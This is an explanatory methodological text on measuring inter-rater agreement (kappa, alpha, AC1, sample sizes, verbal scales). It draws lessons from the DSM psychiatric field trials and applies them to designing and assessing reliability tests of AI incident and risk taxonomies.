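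For complete data with unordered labels, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size. Alpha is 0.45 for the injured children. Analysts can also use it for ordered scales by counting larger gaps between ratings as greater disagreement.

#### Several labels for one case

Suppose a chatbot insults a customer and reveals her address. One rater records "insult" and "leaked data", while another records only "leaked data". The simplest approach is to treat each label as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each.

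A team that also wants one overall figure can average the observed agreement and the chance agreement across labels, then apply the formula once. This pooled kappa is better than an average of the labels' separate kappas. Moons and Vandervieren warn that averaging the kappas fails if nobody used one of the labels, because that label's kappa is undefined. They also cite a 2008 simulation in which the pooled kappa was almost always closer to the true value.

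A pooled kappa can hide disagreement about rare labels. Menzner and Leidner show that, when chance agreement is calculated as in Fleiss' kappa, each label's weight is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the proportion of cases given that label. A label that raters use for half of the cases therefore gets about 25 times the weight of one they use for 1%. If engineered pandemics are rare in the data, raters could disagree completely about them with almost no effect on the pooled kappa.

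Another approach measures how much the raters' sets of labels overlap. A method from 1981 divides the number of labels the raters share by the number of different labels they used in total, which gives 1/2 for the rude chatbot. The analyst averages this over all cases and corrects for chance agreement using the average overlap between sets drawn from the whole study.

The methods differ in whether they count two raters as agreeing on a label that neither chose. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three people labelled the biases in four sentences from news articles. The three people chose from a list of 31 types and never used 20 of them.

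| Labels counted | Raw agreement | Pooled kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.90 |
| Only the 11 that someone used | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

Four sentences are far too few to judge these raters, but in any long list of labels, the unused ones raise both raw agreement and AC1. Given how often the raters used each label, AC1 could not have fallen below 0.83 with the full list, so 0.90 is weaker evidence of agreement than it appears.

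Agreement that a label doesn't apply is sometimes informative, as when a tester must check every reply for every hazard. If raters only pick the labels that come to mind, the overlap between the labels they chose is a better measure.

When a taxonomy has domains and subdomains, analysts also need to decide how to count partial agreement. Two raters who choose different subdomains in the same domain of the MIT taxonomy disagree less than two who choose different domains. An analyst could use Krippendorff's alpha and count a disagreement within a domain as half a disagreement. Moons and Vandervieren offer a version of Fleiss' kappa that also handles subcategories.

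### How many cases a test needs

A kappa from 100 reports is only an estimate, and another 100 would give a somewhat different figure. The standard error measures how much it would typically vary. A rough formula, with p now standing for observed agreement and n for the number of cases, is

standard error = √[p × (1 − p) / n] / (1 − chance agreement)

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of kappa.

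| | Common category | Rare category |
|---|---|---|
| Share of "yes" answers | 50% | 10% |
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Standard error with 100 cases | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 95% interval with 100 cases | 0.68 to 0.92 | 0.12 to 0.77 |
| Cases needed for a standard error of 0.1 | 36 | 278 |

The rare category needs almost eight times as many cases because the formula divides by 0.18 instead of 0.50. With only 100 reports, we couldn't tell whether the raters were little better than chance or quite good. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) describes trials that aimed for a standard error below 0.1, which is a sensible target for AI taxonomies too.

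A team that can't find 278 reports could include a larger share than usual of reports likely to involve an injured child. It would then need to weight the results to match the usual mix of reports, or kappa would probably be higher than in everyday use.

The rough formula is good enough for planning, but it treats chance agreement as known exactly. For the final result, an analyst can use a bootstrap, which draws 100 reports at random from the original 100, with some appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculates kappa. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval.

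#### Perfect agreement on a few cases

The formula fails when raters agree on every case, because it gives a standard error of zero. Suppose two raters agree on all 20 cases in a pilot. If their long-run disagreement rate were 14%, they would still have about a 5% chance of doing this (0.86^20). The pilot therefore can't rule out a disagreement rate of about 14%. To rule out a rate of 5% or more by the same standard, they would have to agree on 59 cases in a row.

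In a pilot for MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers classified only 10 incidents. MIT notes that changing the label of one incident would move raw agreement by 10 percentage points.

The reviewers also rated each incident for 10 types of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. These are less informative than ratings of 100 separate incidents, because a reviewer who misread one report could get all ten of its ratings wrong. A bootstrap should therefore resample whole incidents rather than individual ratings.

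Cicchetti and Fleiss found in simulations that a valid analysis using weighted kappa needs at least 20 to 100 cases, depending on the number of levels (*Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa*).

### Verbal scales

Researchers often translate kappa into words, most commonly with a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. The DSM-5 field trials used different words for nearly the same ranges:

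| Kappa | Landis and Koch | DSM-5 field trials |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | Poor | Unacceptable |
| 0 to 0.20 | Slight | Unacceptable |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | Fair | Questionable |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | Moderate | Good |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | Substantial | Very good |
| 0.81 to 1 | Almost perfect | Excellent |

The kappa of 0.44 for injured children is "moderate" on one scale and "good" on the other. Neither label is based on evidence about what happens when raters agree to that degree. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that their ranges were arbitrary but thought the scale would be a useful guide.

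A single word also hides the uncertainty. The interval from 0.12 to 0.77 includes everything from "slight" to "substantial".

Using the same labels for different agreement statistics can mislead readers. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757 for one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder. On Landis and Koch's scale, the kappa indicates "moderate" agreement and the AC1 "substantial" agreement, although both were calculated from the same diagnoses. Vach and Gerke say that nobody should apply the scale to AC1, because the scale was designed for kappa and AC1 is usually higher.

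How much agreement is enough depends on what people will do with the labels. A kappa of 0.60 might be acceptable for a chart of broad trends, but a company that suspends users based on one rater's label should require a higher kappa. The team should set its minimum before the test and explain why it chose that value.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the result and see where the raters disagreed. At a minimum, a report needs:

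- the number of cases and raters, and how often each rater used each label
- raw agreement
- a chance-corrected statistic, chosen in advance, with its 95% interval
- agreement for each category
- the full table of which labels raters confused

The last two items are often the most useful for improving a taxonomy. In the earlier example of hate speech, harassment and leaked data, the overall kappa was 0.70, but the separate kappas were 0.55 for both hate speech and harassment and 1.00 for leaked data. The table shows that raters confused only hate speech and harassment, so the team knows which definitions to rewrite.

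For the injured children, a short report might read:

Two raters read the same 100 incident reports and judged whether each one involved an injured child. They agreed on 90 reports, both saying yes to 5 and no to 85. Each rater also said yes to 5 reports where the other said no. Cohen's kappa, our planned statistic, was 0.44 (95% interval 0.12 to 0.77). Positive agreement was 0.50 and negative agreement was 0.94.

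The team should then reread the ten reports on which the raters disagreed. If most of those reports involve 16- and 17-year-olds, for instance, the definition of "child" needs an age limit.

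## Designing a reliability study: lessons from the DSM field trials

The two raters in the last example read the same reports about injured children. If each had searched separately for news of the incidents, one might have found a victim's age that the other missed, and they would probably have agreed less often. A kappa depends on who the raters are, which cases they see and how they get their evidence. Psychiatrists have varied all three since the 1960s, and their kappas have differed widely.

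### Early studies of disagreement

In a study published in 1962, Aaron Beck, Clyde Ward and colleagues had pairs of psychiatrists examine 153 patients separately. *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* reports that the two psychiatrists agreed on the specific diagnosis for 54% of patients, and for 81% when both were certain. A companion paper had found problems in every earlier study it examined. It recommended varying the psychiatrists' experience, the time between interviews, the use of outside information and the fineness of the categories to see how each affected agreement.

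Ward then looked into the reasons for 40 of the disagreements. In each case, the two psychiatrists met afterwards and tried to work out what had gone wrong. They attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to the diagnostic categories, 32.5% to their own differences, such as how they weighed a symptom, and only 5% to patients giving them different information. The psychiatrists may have been more willing to blame the manual than each other, but the result was a good argument for writing better definitions.

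The US-UK Diagnostic Project tested whether schizophrenia was really more common in New York than in London. Hospital psychiatrists diagnosed it in about 62% of the New York patients and 34% of the London ones. When the project's own psychiatrists interviewed the same patients in a standard way, the figures were about 30% and 35%, so most of the difference came from the doctors. The project also showed videotaped interviews to psychiatrists in both countries. After watching the same tape of one man, about 69% of the Americans and 2% of the British diagnosed him with schizophrenia, so they must have interpreted what they saw differently.

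The most famous study of the period is much weaker evidence that psychiatric diagnosis was unreliable. In 1973 the psychologist David Rosenhan reported that he and seven other healthy people had gone to 12 hospitals claiming to hear voices. All the hospitals admitted them, and 11 of the 12 admissions led to a diagnosis of schizophrenia. Those diagnoses were wrong, but they show that the hospitals agreed very well with each other, even though Lumen Learning describes the study as an experiment on reliability as well as validity.

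Spitzer (1976) called Rosenhan's study "pseudoscience presented as science", because it showed only that psychiatrists don't detect people who fake symptoms. He accepted that Rosenhan had reported the facts honestly, but a 2019 book by the journalist Susannah Cahalan gave reasons to doubt that. She reported that Rosenhan's hospital record described more symptoms than he had admitted to, including suicidal thoughts. She could trace only two of the other participants, and Rosenhan had left one of them out of his results after the man had a good experience in hospital.

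*A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* (Spitzer and Fleiss, 1974) applied kappa to data from earlier studies. Boberg and colleagues list the resulting values as 0.57 for schizophrenia, 0.45 for anxiety and 0.41 for mood disorders. Spitzer and Fleiss considered only values above 0.7 satisfactory and concluded that the reliability of psychiatric diagnosis "is not good".

### The DSM-III trials

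In the late 1970s, Spitzer's team tested drafts of DSM-III, which had new explicit criteria. Pairs of clinicians across the United States diagnosed patients at their own facilities. Some pairs attended the same interview and then wrote down their diagnoses, while others interviewed the patient separately.

In the first results, the overall kappa for the main mental disorders was 0.78 for joint interviews and 0.66 for separate ones. The 1980 manual reported 0.72 overall, with 0.81 for schizophrenia and 0.83 for mood disorders. These figures were much higher than those from 1974, and many psychiatrists thought the reliability problem was solved. Boberg and colleagues note that few researchers studied reliability in ordinary practice afterwards.

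Stuart Kirk and Herb Kutchins, two professors of social work, argued that the team had overstated its success. Mad in America's *How Reliable is the DSM-5?* describes their assessment as more modest than the official one. They objected partly because most of the published kappas were for broad classes. A diagnosis of mania and a diagnosis of depression counted as agreement on "mood disorder", although the two conditions need different drugs. The overall result for separate interviews, 0.66, also fell short of the 0.7 that Spitzer's own team called good.

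The design also made high kappas more likely. Clinicians could choose which patients to evaluate, and nobody checked that the two clinicians assessing a patient kept their diagnoses from each other until both had finished. Many categories had very few cases, and four had a perfect kappa of 1.00, each based on three patients or fewer.

The DSM-IV trials are even harder to compare with ordinary practice. According to the DSM-5 team's *Response to Hasin et al. Letter*, their organisers mainly wanted to know how new criteria would change the number of people with each diagnosis. The trials used carefully selected patients, highly trained interviewers and, for many of the reliability tests, videotapes.

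### The DSM-5 trials

The DSM-5 team wanted to know how well ordinary clinicians would agree about ordinary patients. Clarke, Narrow, Regier and colleagues (2013), in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part I*, describe the procedure at the 11 participating centres:

1. A clinician who would not take part in the diagnosis screened every patient who came to the clinic.
2. A coordinator sorted patients into groups by their existing diagnosis or symptoms. Someone who fitted several groups went into the rarest.
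3. The centre sampled patients from each group, aiming for 50.
4. Two randomly chosen clinicians, both new to the patient, held separate interviews between four hours and two weeks apart. Neither knew the patient's group or the other's diagnosis.
5. Statisticians weighted the results to match the clinic's usual mix of patients.

Sampling by group made the trials feasible, because a centre that sampled at random would have needed 560 people to get a standard error below 0.1 for a disorder that affects 5% of patients. The interval between interviews had to be long enough for clinicians to make independent diagnoses, but short enough that few patients recovered or developed a new illness in the meantime.

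The 279 clinicians included psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and nurses. They had about four hours of training, roughly what any clinician could get after the manual came out, and used their normal interview style. A central team ran the trials, so the groups that had written the criteria did not test their own work.

Even with 2,246 patients, the centres couldn't find enough people with some disorders. Of 60 planned tests, 10 had six patients or fewer and another 11 gave results too imprecise to use. The other 39 covered 23 diagnoses, counting adults and children separately. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* reports the results below, among others. Those for alcohol use disorder and generalised anxiety disorder each come from a single centre, and the rest are pooled from two or more.

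| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (mainly dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 |
| Autism spectrum disorder (children) | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 |
| Major depression (adults) | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 |
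| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder (adults) | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |

The kind of kappa used in these trials is the chance that a second clinician makes a diagnosis when the first has made it, minus the chance when the first has not. At the Houston centre, the kappa for depression was 0.25 and about 36% of patients had the diagnosis. The second clinician had about a 52% chance of diagnosing depression if the first had diagnosed it, and a 27% chance if the first had not. For PTSD at the same centre, the two figures were about 82% and 13%.

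#### Why depression did badly

The criteria for depression had not changed since DSM-IV, so new wording can't explain the low kappa. In *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials* (Psychiatric News), David Kupfer and Helena Kraemer, who helped lead the trials, wrote that the team had included depression and generalised anxiety partly to allow comparison with the earlier trials. Kupfer and Kraemer suspected that both were hard to diagnose because they often occur alongside other disorders and their symptoms fluctuate.

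The Houston results suggest how comorbidity could lower agreement. Suppose a veteran has nightmares, drinks heavily, worries constantly and feels hopeless. One clinician might diagnose PTSD, alcohol use disorder, generalised anxiety and depression. Another might diagnose only PTSD because they think it explains all the symptoms. They would agree about PTSD and disagree about the other three. A rule about when to add a second diagnosis might have improved agreement more than a new definition of depression.

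#### Differences between centres

Reliability differed widely between centres. Borderline personality disorder had a pooled kappa of 0.54, but 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. Mild neurocognitive disorder had a pooled kappa of 0.48, but 0.76 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.18 at UCLA. Both pooled kappas count as "good" on the trials' scale, but neither is close to the result at either centre.

Disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a new diagnosis for children with severe and frequent outbursts, had a kappa of 0.49 at one centre but only 0.06 and 0.11 at two others. The first centre saw mostly hospital inpatients. Their symptoms may have been more severe, and staff could watch them for longer. Testing the diagnosis at that centre alone would have made it look much more reliable than it was elsewhere.

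All 11 centres were also large academic centres. The journal editorial *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5* points out that clinicians working alone may lack the resources for even this much training.

### How much the design matters

In Psychiatric News' *DSM Developers Employ Strategies to Strengthen Diagnostic Reliability*, Kraemer distinguishes two sources of disagreement. Clinicians can interpret the same information differently, and patients can present differently from one day to the next. A test-retest design, with separate interviews, captures both sources, while a shared-evidence design, in which everyone judges the same interview, captures only differences in interpretation.

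In 2015, Michael Chmielewski and colleagues compared the two designs directly, using DSM-IV criteria and the same structured interview for both. The average kappa was 0.80 when a second rater listened to a recording of the first interview, but 0.47 when a second interviewer saw the patient separately. These figures resemble the DSM-IV and DSM-5 results respectively, so a change of design could account for much of the apparent decline in reliability.

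The patients' ratings of their own symptoms were very stable between the two interviews, and changes in those ratings did not predict changes in diagnosis. The interviewers were probably getting different information from the same people. A second rater who listens to a recording of the first interview hears only the answers to that interviewer's questions. If the interviewer never asks about a manic episode, neither rater will diagnose one, and the study will count this as agreement.

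The gap is sometimes smaller. *Psychiatric comorbidities in hoarding disorder* cites tests of a newer structured interview in which separate interviews lowered agreement only slightly, and kappa for depression was still at least 0.75. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* reports a kappa of 0.77 for depression when 60 people had the same standardised interview twice. Fixed questions seem to help, probably because both interviewers then collect similar evidence, but they don't guarantee good agreement. A 2026 review of 57 studies, *Test-Retest Reliability of Standardized Diagnostic Interviews for Common Adult Psychiatric Disorders*, found only moderate reliability overall, with large differences between studies.

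In one small study, separate interviews even produced better agreement than video ratings for a pain disorder. *The Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women for DSM‐5 and ICD‐11* reports a kappa of 1.00 when two people interviewed the same patient and 0.77 when raters watched a video. But the patients were simulated and could give both interviewers the same story.

In the World Health Organization's field studies for ICD-11, the current edition of its manual, clinicians diagnosed each patient from the same evidence. In the main study of adults, published in 2018, pairs of clinicians in 13 countries attended the same interviews with 1,806 patients. Kappas ranged from 0.45 for dysthymia, a long-lasting form of low mood, to 0.88 for social anxiety disorder. These figures don't show that ICD-11 is more reliable than DSM-5, because nobody knows how well the ICD-11 clinicians would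 have agreed if they had interviewed patients separately.

Shared evidence doesn't always lead to high agreement either. Boberg's doctors read the same written cases, and their agreement score was still only 0.48. Agreement depended heavily on the case. For a typical case of bipolar disorder, 94% chose the expected diagnosis. For one case written to fit schizophrenia, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% chose schizophrenia. If the study had used only typical cases, psychiatric diagnosis would have looked very reliable. More experienced doctors did not agree significantly more often than others, so hiring senior raters may not solve the problem.

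### The dispute over acceptable kappa

Before the DSM-5 results came out, Kraemer, Kupfer and colleagues published their expectations. According to Mad in America, they said a kappa above 0.8 would "be almost miraculous" and one between 0.6 and 0.8 would be "cause for celebration". They considered 0.4 to 0.6 a realistic goal and 0.2 to 0.4 acceptable.

They argued that psychiatry shouldn't have to meet a higher standard than the rest of medicine. When doctors examined the same patients separately, kappas were 0.36 to 0.60 for detecting anaemia from the inside of the eyelid, and 0.07 to 0.26 for various findings in pelvic examinations. They also thought a diagnosis with a low kappa could be useful if the disorder was rare. If 5% of patients have a disorder and kappa is 0.20, a second clinician will diagnose it in 24% of the patients whom the first one diagnosed, but in only 4% of the others.

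Spitzer and two colleagues replied that the DSM-III trials had already achieved a kappa of 0.66 with separate interviews, so anything below 0.6 was concerning. They also pointed out that one of the medical studies Kraemer's group had cited, on skin infections in children, described its own kappas of about 0.4 as poor. A critic in Psychiatric Times wrote that accepting kappas of 0.2 to 0.4 would take psychiatry back more than 30 years, to DSM-II.

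Kraemer's group answered that the DSM-III figures were probably too high because clinicians had chosen their own patients and could have known each other's diagnoses. They were right that 0.66 was not a fair target for the new trials. But low agreement elsewhere in medicine doesn't make a psychiatric diagnosis more useful. A doctor can check for suspected anaemia with a blood test, but a psychiatrist has no such test for depression and may prescribe a drug based on the interview.

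The argument about rare disorders is better, but it depends on how the diagnosis is used. If one clinician's diagnosis raises the chance that a second clinician will make the same diagnosis from 4% to 24%, it could help a clinic decide whom to examine again. It would be a poor basis for treatment, because the second clinician would disagree about three times out of four.

### What happened to the categories that failed

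According to Kupfer and Kraemer, the team revised or dropped the three diagnoses with "unacceptable" kappas. Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, for example, did not become a diagnosis in DSM-5. Depression and generalised anxiety stayed, although Kupfer and Kraemer acknowledged that the low reliability of these two diagnoses was a concern for clinical decisions. Removing depression from the manual would have been absurd, since millions of people were already receiving treatment for it.

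Attenuated psychosis syndrome, a proposed diagnosis for people with mild psychotic symptoms, ended up in the DSM-5 section for conditions that need more study. *Values and DSM-5* reports that the official reason was the failure to recruit enough patients. The diagnosis had a kappa of 0.46 in Toronto, but the confidence interval ran from almost 0 to 0.81. The article criticises the American Psychiatric Association for not discussing other reasons. Many people had objected that the diagnosis could harm young people who would never develop psychosis, and a reliability study could not have settled that objection.

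The team had planned a second set of trials but cancelled it, as 1boringoldman's *speaking of forests…* (2012) complains, so clinicians had less evidence about whether the revised definitions worked better. Most of the manual was not tested at all. *Book Review: Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* quotes the psychologist Stijn Vanheule, who counted 347 categories in DSM-5 and found that researchers could calculate kappas for only 20 of them.

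### A field trial for an AI incident taxonomy

Suppose a team has drafted six categories of AI incident, such as "loss of privacy" and "physical injury", and wants to know whether other people can apply them. It could adapt the DSM-5 procedure as follows.

#### Raters

The raters should be people who will use the categories, such as database editors, journalists and regulators' staff. Nobody who wrote the definitions should take part, because they could fill gaps in the codebook from memory. Twelve raters would be enough to avoid relying on one unusual pair. They should get only the codebook and the same short training that later users will get.

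A team could also test a language model as a rater. Two copies of the same model shouldn't count as two independent raters, though, because they are likely to make the same mistakes.

#### Cases

The team should start with every incident reported in a fixed period, including confusing ones. Someone who won't be a rater sorts the incidents roughly into the six categories and "other". The team then samples about 50 from each of the six, or all of them if a category has fewer, plus 50 from "other".

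The weighting matters more than it might seem. Imagine that 1,000 incidents include 50 that look like privacy cases. For simplicity, the team treats the other 950 as one group and samples 50 from it. Two raters then judge whether each sampled incident involves a loss of privacy:

| Group | Both yes | One yes, one no | Both no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely privacy cases (50 of 50) | 35 | 10 | 5 |
| All other incidents (50 of 950) | 0 | 2 | 48 |

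If the team adds the rows together without weighting them, kappa is 0.75. But the two disagreements in the second row stand for about 38 in the full set of incidents, and with the correct weights, kappa is 0.57.

For categories with no real cases, such as engineered pandemics, the team should report results from written scenarios separately, because scenarios are often tidier than news reports.

#### Evidence

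All the sampled incidents should go through a shared-evidence test, in which two raters read the same saved set of reports. The team should then give about 60 of the incidents to pairs of raters who haven't seen them. These raters get only a one-line description, such as "chatbot posts antisemitic replies, July 2025", and each have 30 minutes to find their own evidence. They save every page they use.

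For the Grok incident, one rater might find xAI's statement about the old instructions while another finds only news stories published before it. They could agree that the posts were toxic but disagree about the cause. A test that gave both raters the same reports would miss this problem.

Both raters should search in the same week, since new articles can appear between searches, much as a patient's symptoms can change between interviews. They must also avoid pages that show an existing label, such as an incident's entry in the AI Incident Database.

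Sixty incidents won't give a precise kappa for each category, but they should reveal an overall gap as large as the one Chmielewski's team found. The work is manageable. If a rater needs five minutes to read and label a saved set of reports, 350 incidents with two raters each would take about 58 hours. The separate searches would take another 60 hours, so each of the 12 raters would work for about ten hours.

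For tests of model responses, the shared-evidence design is usually enough, because in practice a rater has the full response. Separate evidence is needed only if each tester writes their own prompts, since two testers could then reach different verdicts on the same model because one asked harder questions.

#### Labels before discussion

Each rater should submit a label, a confidence rating and the passage that supports the label before discussing the case with anyone. The team calculates agreement from these original labels. If raters could change their labels after a discussion, kappa would partly measure how well they persuade each other.

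Raters should be able to choose "not enough evidence." According to the editorial on the DSM-5 trials, the psychiatrists Robins and Guze had an "undiagnosed" category for patients who needed another examination later, whereas the trials required a diagnosis after one interview. Raters who must guess will disagree more, and readers won't be able to tell which labels were guesses.

After the labels are final, the pairs should discuss their disagreements, as Ward's psychiatrists did, and record whether the definition, the evidence or a careless reading caused each one. The pairs may be tempted to blame the definition, so a third person could read the same material and give an opinion.

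#### Choosing a minimum

To choose a minimum kappa before the trial, the team can work out how often a second rater would confirm the first rater's label. If 10% of incidents belong to a category, the second rater would confirm that label about 46% of the time at a kappa of 0.40 and 64% at 0.60. A regulator who opens an investigation whenever a label appears would want a kappa of at least 0.60, and probably a second rater.

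The decision should also take account of the interval around the kappa:

- **Pass:** the whole interval is above the minimum.
- **Fail:** the whole interval is below it.
- **Undecided:** the interval includes the minimum, so the team needs more cases.

With a minimum of 0.40, PTSD would have passed in the DSM-5 trials and depression would have failed. Alcohol use disorder, whose kappa of exactly 0.40 counted as "good" in the trials, would have been undecided. This rule is demanding because, with a standard error of 0.1, a category needs a kappa of about 0.60 to pass. A team that wants a higher minimum will therefore need a larger sample.

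#### When a category fails

Comparing the two kinds of test helps the team decide what to change:

| Shared reports | Separate searches | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agreement | Good agreement | None | Keep the category |
| Good agreement | Poor agreement | Raters find different evidence | List the sources that every rater must check |
| Poor agreement | Poor agreement | The definition is unclear or the distinction is too fine | Rewrite the definition, add a priority rule or merge categories |

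A list of required sources would work like the fixed questions in a structured interview. For a company's chatbot, the list might include the company's own statement, any court documents and at least two news reports.

Suppose raters keep confusing two of the MIT subdomains, "overreliance and unsafe use" and "loss of human agency". An incident in which a man stops seeing his doctor because he trusts a chatbot could fit either. If the team keeps both labels, it should write a rule for such cases and test the rule on new incidents, because raters may remember the correct labels for the old ones.

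Some categories will be too important to drop even after a second failure, as depression was. The team can keep such a category but mark it as provisional, require two raters for every case, and leave it out of published trends. The team should set aside money and time for the second trial before the first one begins, since a team with a publication deadline will be tempted to skip the second.

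## What agreement tests of AI risk taxonomies have found

Agreement scores for AI risk taxonomies range from 0.31 to a perfect 1.00. The tests differ too much for anyone to rank the taxonomies by score, but their differences help explain when raters agree.

Some well-known taxonomies have no agreement score. A single reviewer coded each risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, so there is no second set of labels to compare with the first. According to the AI Incident Database, two annotators independently classify each incident under the CSET harm taxonomy, and colleagues then review the labels. The description gives no agreement figure, although the two sets of labels would be enough to calculate one.

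### The MIT Incident Tracker pilot

The closest thing to a reliability study of the Repository's categories is a pilot from June 2026, which the team behind MIT's AI Incident Tracker ran to find out whether language models could label incidents as consistently as experts. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately read the reports on ten incidents from the AI Incident Database. They followed the same instructions as the models and could not use outside information. The sample had two incidents from each of the Repository's three most common domains and one from each of the other four.

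The reviewers applied five taxonomies to each incident. Two of these have ordered levels, so MIT measured agreement on them with weighted kappa, which was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for risk level under the EU AI Act. For the other three (cause, domain and subdomain), MIT counted exact matches, a method that doesn't correct for agreement by chance.

The agreement score for severity is about as low as the kappa of 0.28 for depression in the DSM-5 trials. The two statistics are not quite the same, but the MIT reviewers had an advantage in reaching agreement because they read the same reports.

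MIT suggests that the reviewers disagreed because they differed in experience, the reports were incomplete and the taxonomies required judgement. The mix of ratings probably mattered too. Reviewers rated ten types of harm for every incident, including damage to infrastructure and harm to the environment, and most incidents involve only a few of them. If most of the 100 ratings were at the bottom of the scale, agreement on those would raise kappa only slightly.

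Some types of harm are also harder to rate than others. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) estimated from spot-checks of an earlier version of the tracker that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. These gaps were more common for harms that depend on a report's wording than for countable harms. For example, two readers will usually agree on how many people died in a crash, but they can reasonably disagree about how badly a fake video damaged democratic norms.

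### Near-perfect scores from insiders

Allaham and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.97 after two of them labelled 1,060 negative effects of AI taken from news articles. They started with 16 categories from AIR 2024, created new ones for effects that didn't fit, and ended up with 31. They kept revising the new definitions as they worked.

Agreement that high is unusual with so many categories, but the cases were simple. A language model had already reduced each article to short statements of single effects, such as "weakening journalism", so the raters never had to decide which of several harms in a story mattered most. The raters had also written the new definitions themselves. They must have settled on the new categories during the coding, so their labels may not have been fully independent.

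GPT-4o did much worse with the same definitions. Allaham and colleagues compared its labels with their own after merging the 31 categories into 12 broader ones. Its average F1 was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. (F1 combines the share of correct labels that a model finds with the share of its labels that are correct.) When GPT-4o disagreed with the two raters, it usually chose another plausible category, and only about 15% of its labels were plainly wrong. GPT-4o is an old model, but this pattern suggests that the definitions often allowed more than one answer and that the raters shared an understanding they had not written down.

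In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Microsoft engineers Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) sorted 156 serious failures of the company's systems for running AI models into four root causes: infrastructure, model configuration, the inference engine (the software that runs the model) and operations. Two raters first tried a draft rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents, discussed their disagreements and revised the rules. Five engineers then labelled about 31 incidents each, and the team relabelled a random 31 to check the labels. Kappa was 0.89, with a 95% interval from 0.75 to 1.00.

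The paper reports raw agreement of about 90%, which is slightly too low for a kappa of 0.89. About 60% of the incidents were inference engine failures and 20% infrastructure failures, so chance agreement was probably around 42%. With that much chance agreement, a kappa of 0.89 would require 29 matches out of 31, or 94%. Either way, the raters disagreed on only two or three incidents.

These engineers could read internal postmortems, system logs and error rates, which people outside the company almost never see. When an incident had several causes, their rule was to choose the one that came first in the incident summary. For example, when a faulty machine makes requests time out, the label would be "infrastructure" if the summary began with the machine and "inference engine" if it began with the timeouts. Raters who follow this rule will agree, but their agreement is weak evidence that they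 have found the main cause.

### When mechanism and consequence point to different labels

In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) sorted 50 failures of AI systems into six classes. A machine learning engineer at Meta labelled 20 of them, given only the class definitions and descriptions of the incidents, and chose the same class as Bajaj all 20 times, for a reported kappa of 1.00.

Twenty matches in a row are still consistent with a long-run disagreement rate of about 14%. Bajaj also discloses that the engineer had written a related paper, which Bajaj cites, so the two may think about these failures in similar ways.

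The more useful result is a list of four incidents that the engineer found ambiguous. In two of them, a chatbot had invented legal advice or court cases. These could be classed as "model drift" for their mechanism, a model making things up, or as "safety and compliance" for their consequence, legal liability. Both raters chose "safety and compliance".

In the other two cases, the raters classified the incident by its cause. One was an error by a Waymo self-driving car in difficult lighting, which could have gone under "model drift" or "evaluation". Both raters chose "evaluation" because the description named a gap in the company's tests as the cause. The other was a slowdown in Amazon's Alexa that took 11 days to reverse. The delay suggested poor monitoring, but both raters blamed the servers and chose "infrastructure".

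So the two raters classified by consequence twice and by cause twice, apparently without a written rule for choosing between them. Two other engineers might always classify by cause and also get an agreement score of 1.00. The two pairs would then publish different numbers of safety failures from the same incidents, much as psychiatrists in New York and London once reported different rates of schizophrenia. Recording cause and consequence in separate fields, or writing a rule for which takes priority, would avoid this.

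### Incidents involving children

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, recorded harms and causes separately. They collected 1,331 reported incidents in which AI harmed or might have harmed a child. They labelled each incident with the harm to the child, any wider harm to society and the main "failure mode", meaning the failure most directly involved.

At a high school near Baltimore, for example, an AI weapons detector flagged a student's bag of chips as a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team recorded the harm as a loss of rights and freedoms and the failure mode as poor reliability. Another coder might reasonably have blamed the school for not having a person check the image before the police responded. The team noted this as a contributing failure, but its scheme allowed only one failure mode per incident.

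Two members of the team independently coded 150 randomly chosen incidents. Before they discussed their disagreements, alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag marking incidents where the reports left the harm unclear and the coders assumed a plausible worst case.

This is probably the most informative of the human studies, because it used a random sample of real incidents and the team published its pre-consensus scores and named the categories that caused trouble. However, the coders had helped develop the codebook, so outsiders might agree less often.

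Coders had the most trouble with two distinctions. One was between breaking the norms of a setting and failing to comply with rules. A school that scans pupils' faces without asking their parents might be doing both. The other was between improper and malicious use, which depends on intent. If a student uses a chatbot to write insults about a classmate and says it was a joke, a coder may not be able to tell from a news story whether the use was improper or malicious.

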